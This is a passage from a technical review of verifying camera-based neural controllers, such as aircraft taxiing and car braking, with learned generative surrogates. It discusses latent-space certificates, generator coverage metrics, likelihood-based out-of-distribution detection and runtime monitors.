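Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replaced the statistical certificate with a deterministic proof. They trained the same kind of autoencoder for each type of change, connected its generator to the classifier, and used a network verifier to check every code in a ball. The generator's last layer uses S-shaped functions, which most verifiers handle poorly. Their method encloses each curve between straight lines. If the verifier finds a false counterexample, the method tightens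 the lines at that point and tries again.

Of 100 MNIST digits with a shear, which slants the image, 76 were certified at a latent radius of 0.1, four at 0.2 and none at 0.5. For fog on CIFAR-10, the numbers at the same radii were 84, 64 and 11. Each certificate covers a ball in latent space centred on the average change for that image, with its radius in units of the prior's spread. Even with a single latent dimension, a radius of 0.1 would hold only 8 percent of the prior's probability and a radius of 0.5 only 38 percent, and both figures shrink with more dimensions. Most of the shears that are likely under the generator therefore fall outside the certified set.

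Wu and colleagues cite the theorem of Wong and Kolter and show sample images to support the claim that their generators capture real changes. Their main text gives no error on held-out pairs. They acknowledge that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice and propose that people inspect the generated changes and any counterexamples. But every counterexample is an image the generator can make, so inspection cannot reveal images that the generator leaves out. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints this work, still describes the changes as "defined via the output set of a generative model". Under that definition, the generator automatically covers every change, but the certificate is not guaranteed to apply to real fog.

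In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) removed the generator from the proof. They attach an invertible layer to the middle of the classifier, so that each set of internal features corresponds to exactly one latent code. The verifier starts from a set of codes, inverts the layer to recover the features, and checks only the rest of the classifier. In one test on faces, this method verified 99 of 100 cases, averaging 0.4 seconds each. The usual arrangement, with a deep generator in front of the classifier, verified 64, averaging about 22 seconds each.

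This design also makes coverage easy to check. If a real image's code lies in the verified set, the proof applies to that image exactly, with no search or tolerance. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that real changes can fall outside the set. To measure how far, they created images with known intermediate changes, such as an object partly turned, and calculated each code's distance from the verified path between the two extremes. Most distances were small compared with those in an untrained latent space, but the proof does not apply to images whose codes lie off the path, and they did not widen the verified set to include those codes. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) similarly represents a change as a straight segment in latent space, after lightly retraining the generator so that the changed images should lie along it.

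Later work has extended the certificates more than the coverage tests. The shear generator became a benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), which compares verifiers on shared problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a generator that draws the vehicle ahead at a requested distance. Verifiers must prove that a discriminator's estimate of the distance agrees with the requested one. This tests one learned network against another and uses no real photographs.

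In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) certified bird and object classifiers by smoothing in latent space and in a space of named features. They tested only on generated images and caution that results may differ for real images the generator cannot produce.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) uses text instead of a trained image generator to define image changes. Vision-language models convert images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, so a pair of phrases such as "gyoza" and "triangular gyoza" defines a direction of change. In one example, the certificate shows that the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77 percent of the change and then becomes "samosa". To allow for mismatch between text and images, the method requires the label's lead over each rival to exceed a tolerance δ times the distance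 between the two labels' vectors. The user must set δ, because estimating the mismatch would need extra annotation. Wong and Kolter measured their method's mismatch but left it out of their certificates.

Yang and colleagues compared their predictions with sequences of real photographs. For each sequence, they calculated the share of the change over which the label stayed the same. When the viewpoint changed, the text-based prediction of this share was off by an average of 26.8 percentage points for aircraft. The difference was zero for flowers, but they note that a zero can arise when the label never changes along the real sequence. The comparison does not test whether each photograph lies within δ of the path that the certificate covers.

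## Image generators that left out parts of their data

Most research on what generators leave out was done to make generators of faces, bedrooms or churches show the full variety of their training photographs, not to support safety proofs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) showed that a GAN, then the best kind of image generator, could omit whole classes of object and still produce convincing pictures.

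### Missing people, fences and cushions

Bau and colleagues ran 10,000 generated images and 10,000 training photographs through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 object classes. They then compared the average area of each class in the two sets. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few pixels of people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

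"Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate" summarises the difference in object areas between real and generated images as a single distance, which is zero when the averages and covariances agree. For generators of bedroom images, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedroom images had a distance of 5.57 from each other, so even the best generator's mismatch was about four times the sampling noise. StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people.

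Rarity does not fully explain the omissions. The church generator left out people but not fountains, although people are more common in the training photographs. An engineer therefore can't predict what a generator will leave out just by listing the rarest items in the data.

Area statistics do not identify particular photographs that the generator cannot reproduce. To find them, Bau and colleagues needed to search for the latent value whose image best matches a given photograph. Ordinary searches failed on the 15-layer Progressive GAN, even for images the generator had produced itself, so a poor match to a photograph could have been caused by the search rather than the generator.

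Layer inversion sets aside the generator's early layers and searches over the inputs to the later ones. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, because the early layers' outputs are among their possible inputs. If the later layers cannot produce an image, neither can the whole generator. On 100 generated images, the search recovered the original with an accuracy above 99 percent, so when it failed on a real photograph, the cause was more likely the generator than the search. The reconstructions left out people and fences entirely, rather than blurring or distorting them.

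This is strong evidence of a gap, but not proof. The search starts from a guess by a network trained on generated images, and a penalty keeps it close to that guess, so the search may do worse on a photograph unlike anything the generator makes. A good reconstruction doesn't prove coverage either, because the later layers can produce images that the whole generator cannot. The verifier-based search used for the runway generator has neither weakness, but it depends on the generator having very few inputs.

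### Counting images by their duplicates

In a group of 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over half, even though there are 365 possible days. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used this fact to estimate how many distinct images a generator can produce. They generated a batch of images, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye whether any pair showed the same image. They repeated this with new batches.

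If a generator chooses evenly among N images, the probability of a duplicate in a batch of M is about

1 − exp(−M² / 2N).

Suppose half of all batches of 400 contain a duplicate. Then 400² / 2N equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, which gives N ≈ 115,000. Arora and Zhang used the simpler estimate 400², or 160,000.

These figures are for a face generator trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. It could produce fewer distinct faces than its training set contained. The duplicated faces differed from the nearest training photographs, so the generator was not copying them. A design called ALI reached the same duplicate rate only in batches of 1,000, which suggests it could produce about a million distinct faces. A leading generator trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 repeated cars in batches of just 50, which suggests about 2,500 distinct cars.

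One theoretical explanation is that a discriminator of limited size can fail to detect that a generator has only a small stock of images. In a rough experiment, the estimated number of different faces the generator could produce grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. In *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, a later version of the work, Arora, Risteski and Zhang proved that ALI's training objective cannot rule out severe mode collapse either.

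The test assumes that the generator produces its possible images with roughly equal probability. If one image has a 10 percent chance of appearing, it will appear at least twice in about 61 percent of batches of 20, even if the generator can also make billions of others. Duplicates can therefore be used to estimate how many images make up most of the output, but not how many the generator can produce. This matters because a safety proof also covers the rare images.

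The count also does not show which images are missing. A few thousand well-spaced images might cover a short stretch of runway within the tolerance, but images without centreline dashes would not, however varied they were. The test does not work on blurred images, because it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same. Arora and Zhang had this problem with faces from a variational autoencoder.

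### One distance for two faults

The most widely used score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. An image classifier converts each real and generated image into a list of numbers, called features. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance of the real features, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those of the generated ones, the Fréchet distance is

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Bau and colleagues used the same formula with object areas as the features.

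With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has a distance of 0.25, and so does one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. FID therefore cannot distinguish the first generator, whose images are all slightly off, from the second, which produces mostly typical images and few unusual ones.

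A distance of zero does not imply coverage. Suppose half the real images have a feature value of −1 and half have +1, while the generator produces 0 three quarters of the time, −2 one eighth of the time, and +2 one eighth of the time. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance is zero, but every real image is one unit from the nearest generated one.

*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) gives practical examples of this problem. Two versions of a face generator had almost the same FID, although one made good images with limited variety and the other made nearly all low-quality images. The generator BigGAN had a good FID for lemons and broccoli but missed much of the variation in both.

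An outlier can also change the distance considerably. In the one-feature example, if 99 generated images match the real mean and standard deviation, adding one with a value of 10 raises the distance from 0 to about 0.18.

### Four scores from nearest neighbours

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) proposed replacing the single number with separate measures of fidelity and coverage. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then introduced a version based on nearest neighbours. It draws a ball around each real image x, in feature space, that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Call this ball B(x), and let B(y) be the ball drawn in the same way around a generated image y, using generated neighbours. Then:

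- precision = the fraction of generated images that lie in at least one B(x)
- recall = the fraction of real images that lie in at least one B(y)

In this version of recall, the spacing of the generated samples determines the distance that counts as a match, whereas the tester chooses that distance in the version used for the runway generator.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed two alternatives that use only the balls around real images. With M generated images:

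- density = the number of pairs (x, y) with y in B(x), divided by kM
- coverage = the fraction of real images whose B(x) contains at least one generated image

In a small example with k = 1 and a single feature, the real images have values 0, 1, 4 and 5, and the generated images have values 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.1. The generator has missed the real images at 4 and 5. The table gives the scores for this case, and for the same case with one or two images moved far away.

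| Change to the example | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 1.75 | 50% |
| Generated image moves from 1.1 to 12 | 75% | 100% | 1.5 | 50% |
| Real image moves from 5 to 20 | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 75% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 1.75 | 75% |

In the second row, the stray generated image is 11.2 from its nearest generated neighbour, so its ball is wide enough to include the real images at 4 and 5. Recall becomes perfect, although the generator produces nothing closer to either image than before. In the third row, the real image at 4 no longer has a close neighbour, so the radius of its ball grows from 1 to 3. The generated image at 1.1 now counts as covering it, despite being 2.9 away. The balls are widest where real images are scarce, so the test is most lenient for the rarest conditions.

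Naeem and colleagues found that adding outliers to the images from real generators raised recall by more than 11 percent for faces and 15 percent for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2 percent. When they simulated mode dropping by gradually replacing a varied set of handwritten digits with zeros, coverage fell steadily, whereas recall barely changed until zeros made up over 90 percent of the set.

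The coverage score also has a known value for a perfect generator. Each of the k images nearest to x is then equally likely to be real or generated, so the probability that all k are real, which leaves x uncovered, is 1/2ᵏ. With k = 5 and a large sample, a perfect generator scores about 97 percent.

All these scores depend on the network that supplies the features. Naeem and colleagues tested a generator of spoken digits represented as spectrograms (pictures of sound). Recall was 0.029 and coverage 0.020 with features from a network trained on photographs, but 0.572 and 0.653 with features from a network with random weights. For generated handwritten digits, the same change raised density from 0.047 to 0.491. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that two photograph-trained networks gave similar scores for faces, so the choice seems to matter most for images unlike the network's training data.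 A processed runway image of 8 by 16 grey pixels is very unlike an ordinary photograph.

### Simple checks that every score failed

By 2025 researchers had published several more pairs of scores, each correcting some fault in the earlier ones. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs on artificial data where the right behaviour is known. Fourteen of their checks test whether a score measures what it should. Recall and coverage each passed five of these, and the best coverage-type score passed seven. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current score can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, as opposed to better than another.

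Every score failed to detect a large difference in one feature when many other features were identical, a failure especially relevant to coverage gaps. In 64 dimensions, two points drawn from a standard normal distribution are typically about 11.3 apart. Shifting one of them by 3 in a single dimension, enough to put it well outside the usual range, raises the typical distance only to about 11.7. The scores could fail to detect a difference in a runway dash or a narrow shadow for the same reason.

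Räisä and colleagues respond to the objection that real data look nothing like their artificial distributions. They argue that a score that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones, where several difficulties occur together. They accept that an imperfect score can be useful to someone who knows its faults. That is a reasonable defence of using the scores to compare two generators, but a safety proof needs an absolute distance.

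Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to design a score with an absolute meaning. Clipped Coverage counts the generated images in the ball around each real image, gives full credit for k or more, and averages the credit over the real images. A correction then makes the score fall to 1 − q when noise replaces a fraction q of a perfect generator's output. Clipped Coverage passed seven of the same 14 checks, or eight if one accepts the paper's objection to one criterion, but it still failed to detect the difference in a single dimension.

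*CADMA* (2026) addresses a different fault, which is that one generated image can cover several real ones. In the example above, one generated image at 0.5 would cover the real images at both 0 and 1. CADMA instead pairs each generated image with at most one real image and reports the largest fraction of real images it can pair. In tests where the correct score was known, its average error was 0.027, compared with 0.209 for the original coverage score and 0.035 for Clipped Coverage.

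Both repairs lower a generator's score when it produces some kinds of image too rarely. That is useful for comparing distributions, but a safety proof does not need the matching image to be common. If the image at 0.5 is within the tolerance of both real images, it covers both. A low score on the repaired scales is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a coverage gap.

### Diffusion models and rare images

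Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, have since overtaken GANs. Salvy and colleagues scored both kinds of model on images that other researchers had released in 2023, and the diffusion models did better on every dataset. The best Clipped Coverage was about 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and for faces, 0.7 for bedrooms and 1.0 for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. Salvy and colleagues suggest that the size of the training set explains the differences between datasets.

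A generator's average coverage score can rise while it still misses the same real images. Many diffusion models use guidance, a setting that steers sampling towards typical images. In one ImageNet test, guidance raised one such score, Clipped Coverage, because the generator produced more images near real ones it already covered, but it still didn't cover the real images it had missed before.

Image generators still have difficulty with rare subjects. *Cross-fluctuation phase transitions reveal sampling dynamics in diffusion models* (2025) tested Stable Diffusion on rare classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Precision was 0.70, but recall was only 0.15 and coverage 0.27. An improved sampling method raised recall only to 0.19 and coverage to 0.31. A literature review in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise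 concludes that diffusion models and GANs can reach high fidelity but tend to under-represent sparse regions of the data.

One proposed remedy is to train with noise that takes extreme values more often. *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?* (2026) tested this on photographs whose largest class was ten times the size of the smallest. The models trained with this noise recovered fewer images of rare classes than a standard diffusion model did.

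Giving the model labels helps more. In *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025), a diffusion model without labels fitted artificial data worse as the number of separate clusters grew from 9 to 900, while a model given the cluster's label still fitted well at 900. This is encouraging for camera surrogates, which receive the state as a label, but less reassuring about the weather and the condition of the paint, which usually have no label.

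Comparable figures for video models are hard to find. The requirement is also stricter for a model that makes a whole clip from one latent value, because it must match every frame at once.

### From a missing object to a distance

Layer inversion comes closest of these tests to confirming a coverage gap, because it starts from one real image and searches the generator itself. Segmentation shows which kinds of object to investigate. The nearest-neighbour methods can list the real images with no generated image nearby. When *CADMA* did this for StyleGAN-XL, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, the list included old-style aircraft and roosters. An unsampled latent value might still produce a rooster, so the listed images are only candidates for a search. FID and the birthday test do not identify any particular image.

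None of the scores can be converted into a tolerance. A coverage score of 99 percent puts no limit on how far the remaining 1 percent of images lie from anything the generator can produce. The distances are also measured in feature space, where two images can coincide even if they differ in the pixels that determine the steering. The scores usually pool images from every state, but a valid match must come from the same state.

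An engineer could avoid these problems by measuring pixel distances separately for each state and reporting the largest distance from any test image to its nearest generated sample. That figure could still be too high, because an untried latent value might give a closer match, or too low, because an untested real image might lie further away, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case. For a small surrogate, a verifier can remove the first error but not the second, which comes from real images that nobody has collected.

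## Out-of-distribution scores that ranked foreign images as normal

The tests described so far take place before a system goes into service, on previously collected images. A monitor could instead check each camera image during operation and raise an alarm if the surrogate does not cover it. This monitor could be an out-of-distribution detector, a program that flags inputs unlike a model's training data. Many detectors use likelihood, the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image, and treat images with a low density as foreign.

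### House numbers scored above photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this score can rank images in the wrong order. Their main model was Glow, a normalising flow. A flow is an invertible network f that converts an image x into a latent vector of the same length, and it gives an exact density:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

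The first term is the log density of the latent vector under a standard normal distribution. The second corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training set | Training images | Test images from the same set | Foreign images |
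|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, so the model's density for a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical test photograph. A variational autoencoder and PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs. Averaging five separately trained flows did not fix the problem. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs.

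Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to the lower contrast of the house-number images in SVHN. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less around those averages, so in their words SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Using an approximate calculation for a restricted kind of flow, they showed that this lower variance raises the likelihood whatever the network's weights. Moving pixels towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood of both sets, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

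This result is worrying for a runway camera. Thick fog or a fogged lens lowers contrast, so a likelihood monitor could score a nearly blank image as more normal than a clear view of the centre line. If the surrogate is a GAN, the monitor would also need a separate model, because a GAN's likelihood is hard even to approximate.

### Dense regions that hold almost nothing

The CIFAR-10 model never generated anything that looked like a house number, even though it gave house numbers a higher density. A standard normal distribution in many dimensions shows how this can happen. Its density is highest at the centre, but density is probability per unit of volume, and very little volume lies near the centre. The volume at distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ⁻¹ in d dimensions, so almost all the probability lies in a thin shell at a distance of about √d.

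With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55.4, and nearly every sample lies between 52 and 59. The density is e¹⁵³⁶ times higher at the centre than on the shell, a difference of 0.72 bits per dimension, but a sample will practically never land at the centre. If the centre represents a plain grey image, samples will look like noise instead.

A distribution's typical set is the region where its samples almost always fall, which here is the shell. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether images belong to this set. The test averages −log p(x) over a batch of images and compares the result with the training average. It flags the batch as out-of-distribution if the difference, in either direction, exceeds a threshold set on held-out images.

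For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s and taking one picture a second would travel 50 metres while collecting ten images. Consecutive frames resemble each other, so ten of them carry less information than ten independent images.

For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as those of faces, and no threshold could separate the two. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) describes a way to deliberately produce foreign images with normal likelihoods. The method converts a foreign image to its latent vector, rescales the vector to length √d, and converts it back. The resulting images had likelihoods in the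 normal range for almost all the dataset pairs tested.

### Subtracting what any image model would predict

Another repair scores an image x by log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is a background model of images in general. Simple images have high likelihoods under both models, so the subtraction removes much of their advantage. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reviews methods in which p₀ is a second trained network or an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. The compressor version is called a complexity correction, because the size of the compressed file measures how complex the image is.

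Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per pixel value under the flow and 6 under PNG, while a house number takes 2.4 under the flow and 3.5 under PNG. The flow uses 2.5 fewer bits per value than PNG on the photograph but only 1.1 fewer on the house number, so the corrected score ranks the photograph as more normal.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, many of which are common to all images. This is a reason to expect the likelihood ratio to work. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the ratio as a principled method. But somebody has to choose the background model, and that choice determines which foreign images the detector can recognise. A related method, likelihood regret, avoids the choice by briefly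 retraining the model on each test image and measuring how much the likelihood improves, but it requires extra computation for every image.

### Typical sets or modelling errors

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector that reduces an image to a single score works against every foreign distribution. Many different images share each score, so a foreign source can produce just some of them while keeping the overall distribution of scores unchanged. The detector then does no better than chance. For example, take points from a round two-dimensional normal distribution and move each one onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. Each point keeps the same density under the original distribution, so the distribution of densities is unchanged even though the points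 now form a line.

Zhang and colleagues also reject the typical-set explanation, which implies that house numbers are possible, though very improbable, outcomes of the process that produced CIFAR-10. They find this implausible because nobody would expect that process to yield a house number, even with unlimited samples. They think the true density of house numbers is zero and the model has estimated it wrongly.

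A very small error in a model can make it rank foreign images above normal ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 foreign ones. A model moves 1 percent of its probability from the normal images to the foreign ones and divides it equally among them. Each foreign image now has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than each normal image. Yet only about one in a hundred of the model's samples is foreign, and the average log-likelihood of normal images falls by only about 0.01, from −13.82 to −13.83. The model could therefore have a good held-out likelihood and produce convincing samples despite the fault.

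On this account, typicality tests work by compensating for a known error in the model. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) largely agrees with Zhang and colleagues and bases its own explanation on how much probability a region contains.

Le Lan and Dinh argued that likelihood is unreliable even with a perfect model, because density depends on how the data are represented. Rescaling brightness, for example, can change which of two images has the higher density. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) discusses this objection. Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of representation can give a positive density to an image whose true density is zero. A perfect model can therefore still rule out impossible images, but a runway monitor must also deal with images that are rare but possible, such as one with a shadow at an unusual angle.

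### Learning from normal images alone

A detector usually learns only from normal images, because nobody can collect every kind of foreign one. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when this can work. They call detection learnable if, as the number of normal examples grows, some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that its class of detectors can achieve. The same rate of improvement must hold for every pair of normal and foreign distributions in a stated family.

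If the family contains every possible pair, detection is not learnable with any non-trivial class of detectors, because the two sources can overlap and the same image could come from either. Even without overlap, detection is still not learnable if, for every image, the class contains a detector that can reject it, the class has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), and there is no limit on how many different images a detector may accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension.

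For the fully connected networks studied, detection of foreign inputs that do not overlap with normal ones is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible runway images of 8 by 16 pixels with 256 grey levels, so the result gives little assurance in practice.

A gap between normal and foreign images helps much more. Fang and colleagues show that if the two are always more than a distance τ apart and the input space is closed and bounded, a detector based on distance to the nearest training examples succeeds with enough data. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removes the limit on flexibility and lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Detection was still impossible when the only condition was that normal and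 foreign images do not overlap. It became possible with a gap of τ, or with no overlap and a smooth density for either the normal or the foreign images. A coverage monitor cannot count on a gap, because conditions can change gradually. As fog thickens, for example, the images pass from just inside the tolerance to just outside it.

### Detectors in 2026

Bomatter and colleagues tested modern continuous flows, which transform images into noise along a smooth path, and found that likelihood was still unreliable. Typicality and a method that combines several likelihood statistics also inherited biases from the likelihood.

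Their own detector tests whether an image's 3,072 latent values look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, as they should if the image is normal. One statistic compares the values' distribution with the expected bell curve, and another measures correlations between them. The alarm depends on whichever statistic is more unusual compared with a calibration set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) had earlier introduced a test that also checks whether a transformed image looks like white noise. Rescaling the latent vector would probably not defeat the newer detector so easily, because rescaling changes the vector's length but not the correlations between its values.

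The new detector consistently outperformed the three likelihood methods when the foreign images came from another dataset. Calibration limits its false alarms on normal images, but there is no similar guarantee on how many foreign images it misses, and a less accurate flow should miss more.

Benchmark scores can also depend on how researchers prepare the images. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the detector scores a random foreign image as more anomalous than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that scored 0.999 at separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces when researchers enlarged the lower-resolution images. When they shrank the higher-resolution images instead, the score fell to 0.502, because the detector had been responding to blur.

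Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss some coverage gaps. One runway generator omitted painted dashes that were common in its training images, so the detector would classify an image of a dash as normal even though the proof doesn't cover it.

### Searching the surrogate during operation

The monitor that most directly checks the proof's assumption repeats the recall search on every frame. It holds the state s fixed and raises an alarm if it finds no allowed latent value that brings the generated image within δ of the camera image. The impossibility theorems do not apply to this check because the monitor does not have to learn which images the proof covers, since the generator's weights and the tolerance define them exactly.

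If the proof allows for δ, it covers an aircraft that starts in the first box until the monitor's first alarm, even if the surrogate fails to cover other images the camera might have taken. The monitor has to finish each check before the controller acts, or one unchecked action gets through. With a tolerance of zero, as in the taxiing proof, almost every real image would cause an alarm.

Missing a match is a safe error because it causes only a false alarm, but false alarms can still make the system unusable. At one frame a second, a false alarm on one frame in a thousand would stop the aircraft about every 17 minutes. Restarting the search from several points would reduce the number of false alarms, though an image that is difficult from one starting point may be difficult from all of them.

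The 50 gradient steps that Wong and Kolter used would take roughly as much computation as generating 150 images, since each step needs a forward pass through the generator and a backward pass, which takes more computation. A verifier-based search can take much longer, but it can stop before finding the exact minimum, as soon as it finds a match within δ or proves that none exists. If time runs out before it does either, the monitor has to raise an alarm.

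Measuring how well a variational autoencoder reconstructs the image takes less computation. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) describes the average error of such reconstructions as an out-of-distribution score. An image is covered, however, if just one reconstruction is within δ of it and that reconstruction's code lies in the set that the proof allows.

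The state is a bigger problem because the tester knows s exactly in a simulator, but during operation the aircraft estimates it from the camera. If the monitor searches over all states, it may match the image to one generated for the wrong position. A separate sensor can narrow the range of states, but the monitor then needs a match for every state still possible, which is a harder search.

With a sufficiently precise sensor, the monitor could skip the image search. The verifier has already calculated a range of steering angles for each cell of the state space. If the actual angle lies within the range for the aircraft's current cell, the next state is covered whatever the image looked like. On the grid of Katz and colleagues, the sensor would have to measure position to within about 17 centimetres and heading to within half a degree. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*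 takes a related approach to a taxiing system, deriving conditions on the perception network's behaviour that a monitor can check during operation to provide the safety guarantee.

### Time to stop

An alarm helps only if the system has something safe to do next and enough time to do it. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s is heading 10 degrees away from the centre line when the camera produces an image the model doesn't cover. If detection takes one second and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 2 m/s every second, it travels 11.25 metres before stopping and moves about 2 metres sideways. Stopping is safe only if the edge is further away than that, so the monitored system needs its own safety margin. Stopping is also a poor choice on a runway where another aircraft is about to land.

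*Collins Aerospace's Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) bases the safety argument on switching to a safe fallback. Engineers cannot trace a network's weights to written requirements, so the design limits the effects of any unexpected behaviour. Monitors check for unsafe or unexpected behaviour and switch control to the fallback when they find it. The design follows an aviation standard for containing complex functions in unmanned aircraft, and ideally uses formal methods to verify the architecture.

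Cofer and colleagues demonstrated such an architecture in 2020 on an aircraft that used a neural network to taxi. The architecture had several different safety monitors and formally synthesised critical components, and it kept the system safe despite defects in the network. This is evidence for the whole arrangement of monitors and fallback, and it doesn't depend on a surrogate covering the camera's images.

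*Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Koutsoukos) describes monitors based on autoencoders and conformal prediction, tested on data that included airport images. This kind of monitor scores each new image and raises an alarm if very few calibration images had scores as extreme. The method limits false alarms in conditions like those of the calibration set, but does not bound missed alarms in new conditions.

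### Filtering counterexamples with a learned model

Toledo and colleagues used a generative model before deployment, to stop verifiers from reporting failures on meaningless images. They placed an autoencoder's decoder in front of the network under test, so every counterexample had to be an image the decoder could make. They checked 20 properties of a clothing classifier with seven tools, running each tool five times on each property.

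To check whether the counterexamples looked like clothing, each image was compared with its reconstruction by a larger autoencoder. The median similarity was below 0.1 for counterexamples found without the decoder and above 0.6 for those found with it. The latter tended to score higher than real test images. That may mean the decoder produced unusually standard examples of clothing, since the smallest latent spaces gave slightly higher scores but less varied images.

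The filter is useful for finding faults because a recognisable failing image is worth investigating. Relying on it is riskier when the verifier finds no failure. For two properties, the tools found counterexamples without the decoder but none with it, and Toledo and colleagues argue that the original counterexamples were probably invalid. But a decoder that leaves out some real clothing would also hide any genuine fault that appears only on that clothing.

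With the decoder included, one verifier also completed 25 proofs, counting repeated runs. The decoder had only two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 units, and the proofs covered latent values from −3 to 3. About 99.5 percent of the decoder's random codes fall in that range, but this figure does not measure what share of real clothing images the decoder can produce. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that proofs of this kind need further work to guarantee that the model represents the inputs faithfully.

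*VeriFlow* (2024) replaces the decoder with a flow and restricts verification either to the main part of the data distribution or to its far tail, where a classifier should not be overconfident. Because a flow is invertible, a monitor could check coverage without a search, as with Hanspal and Lomuscio's invertible layer. But the verifier must still analyse the flow together with the classifier, and the *VeriFlow* experiments used images of only 10 by 10 pixels.

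## Emergency braking with three kinds of learned camera model

A car that brakes for an obstacle faces a busier scene than an aircraft following a painted line, and a generator detailed enough to draw that scene is harder to verify. Three teams have therefore limited what the generator can vary. Cai and colleagues kept random latent variables but confined them to a tiny range. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Closed-loop Reachability Analysis*, removed the latent variables, so each state gives exactly one image. Akinwande and colleagues replaced them with a physical quantity, the height of the sun. All three teams took their driving images from the simulator CARLA, so the "real" camera images in these comparisons are also simulated.

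### The braking task and the part the camera plays

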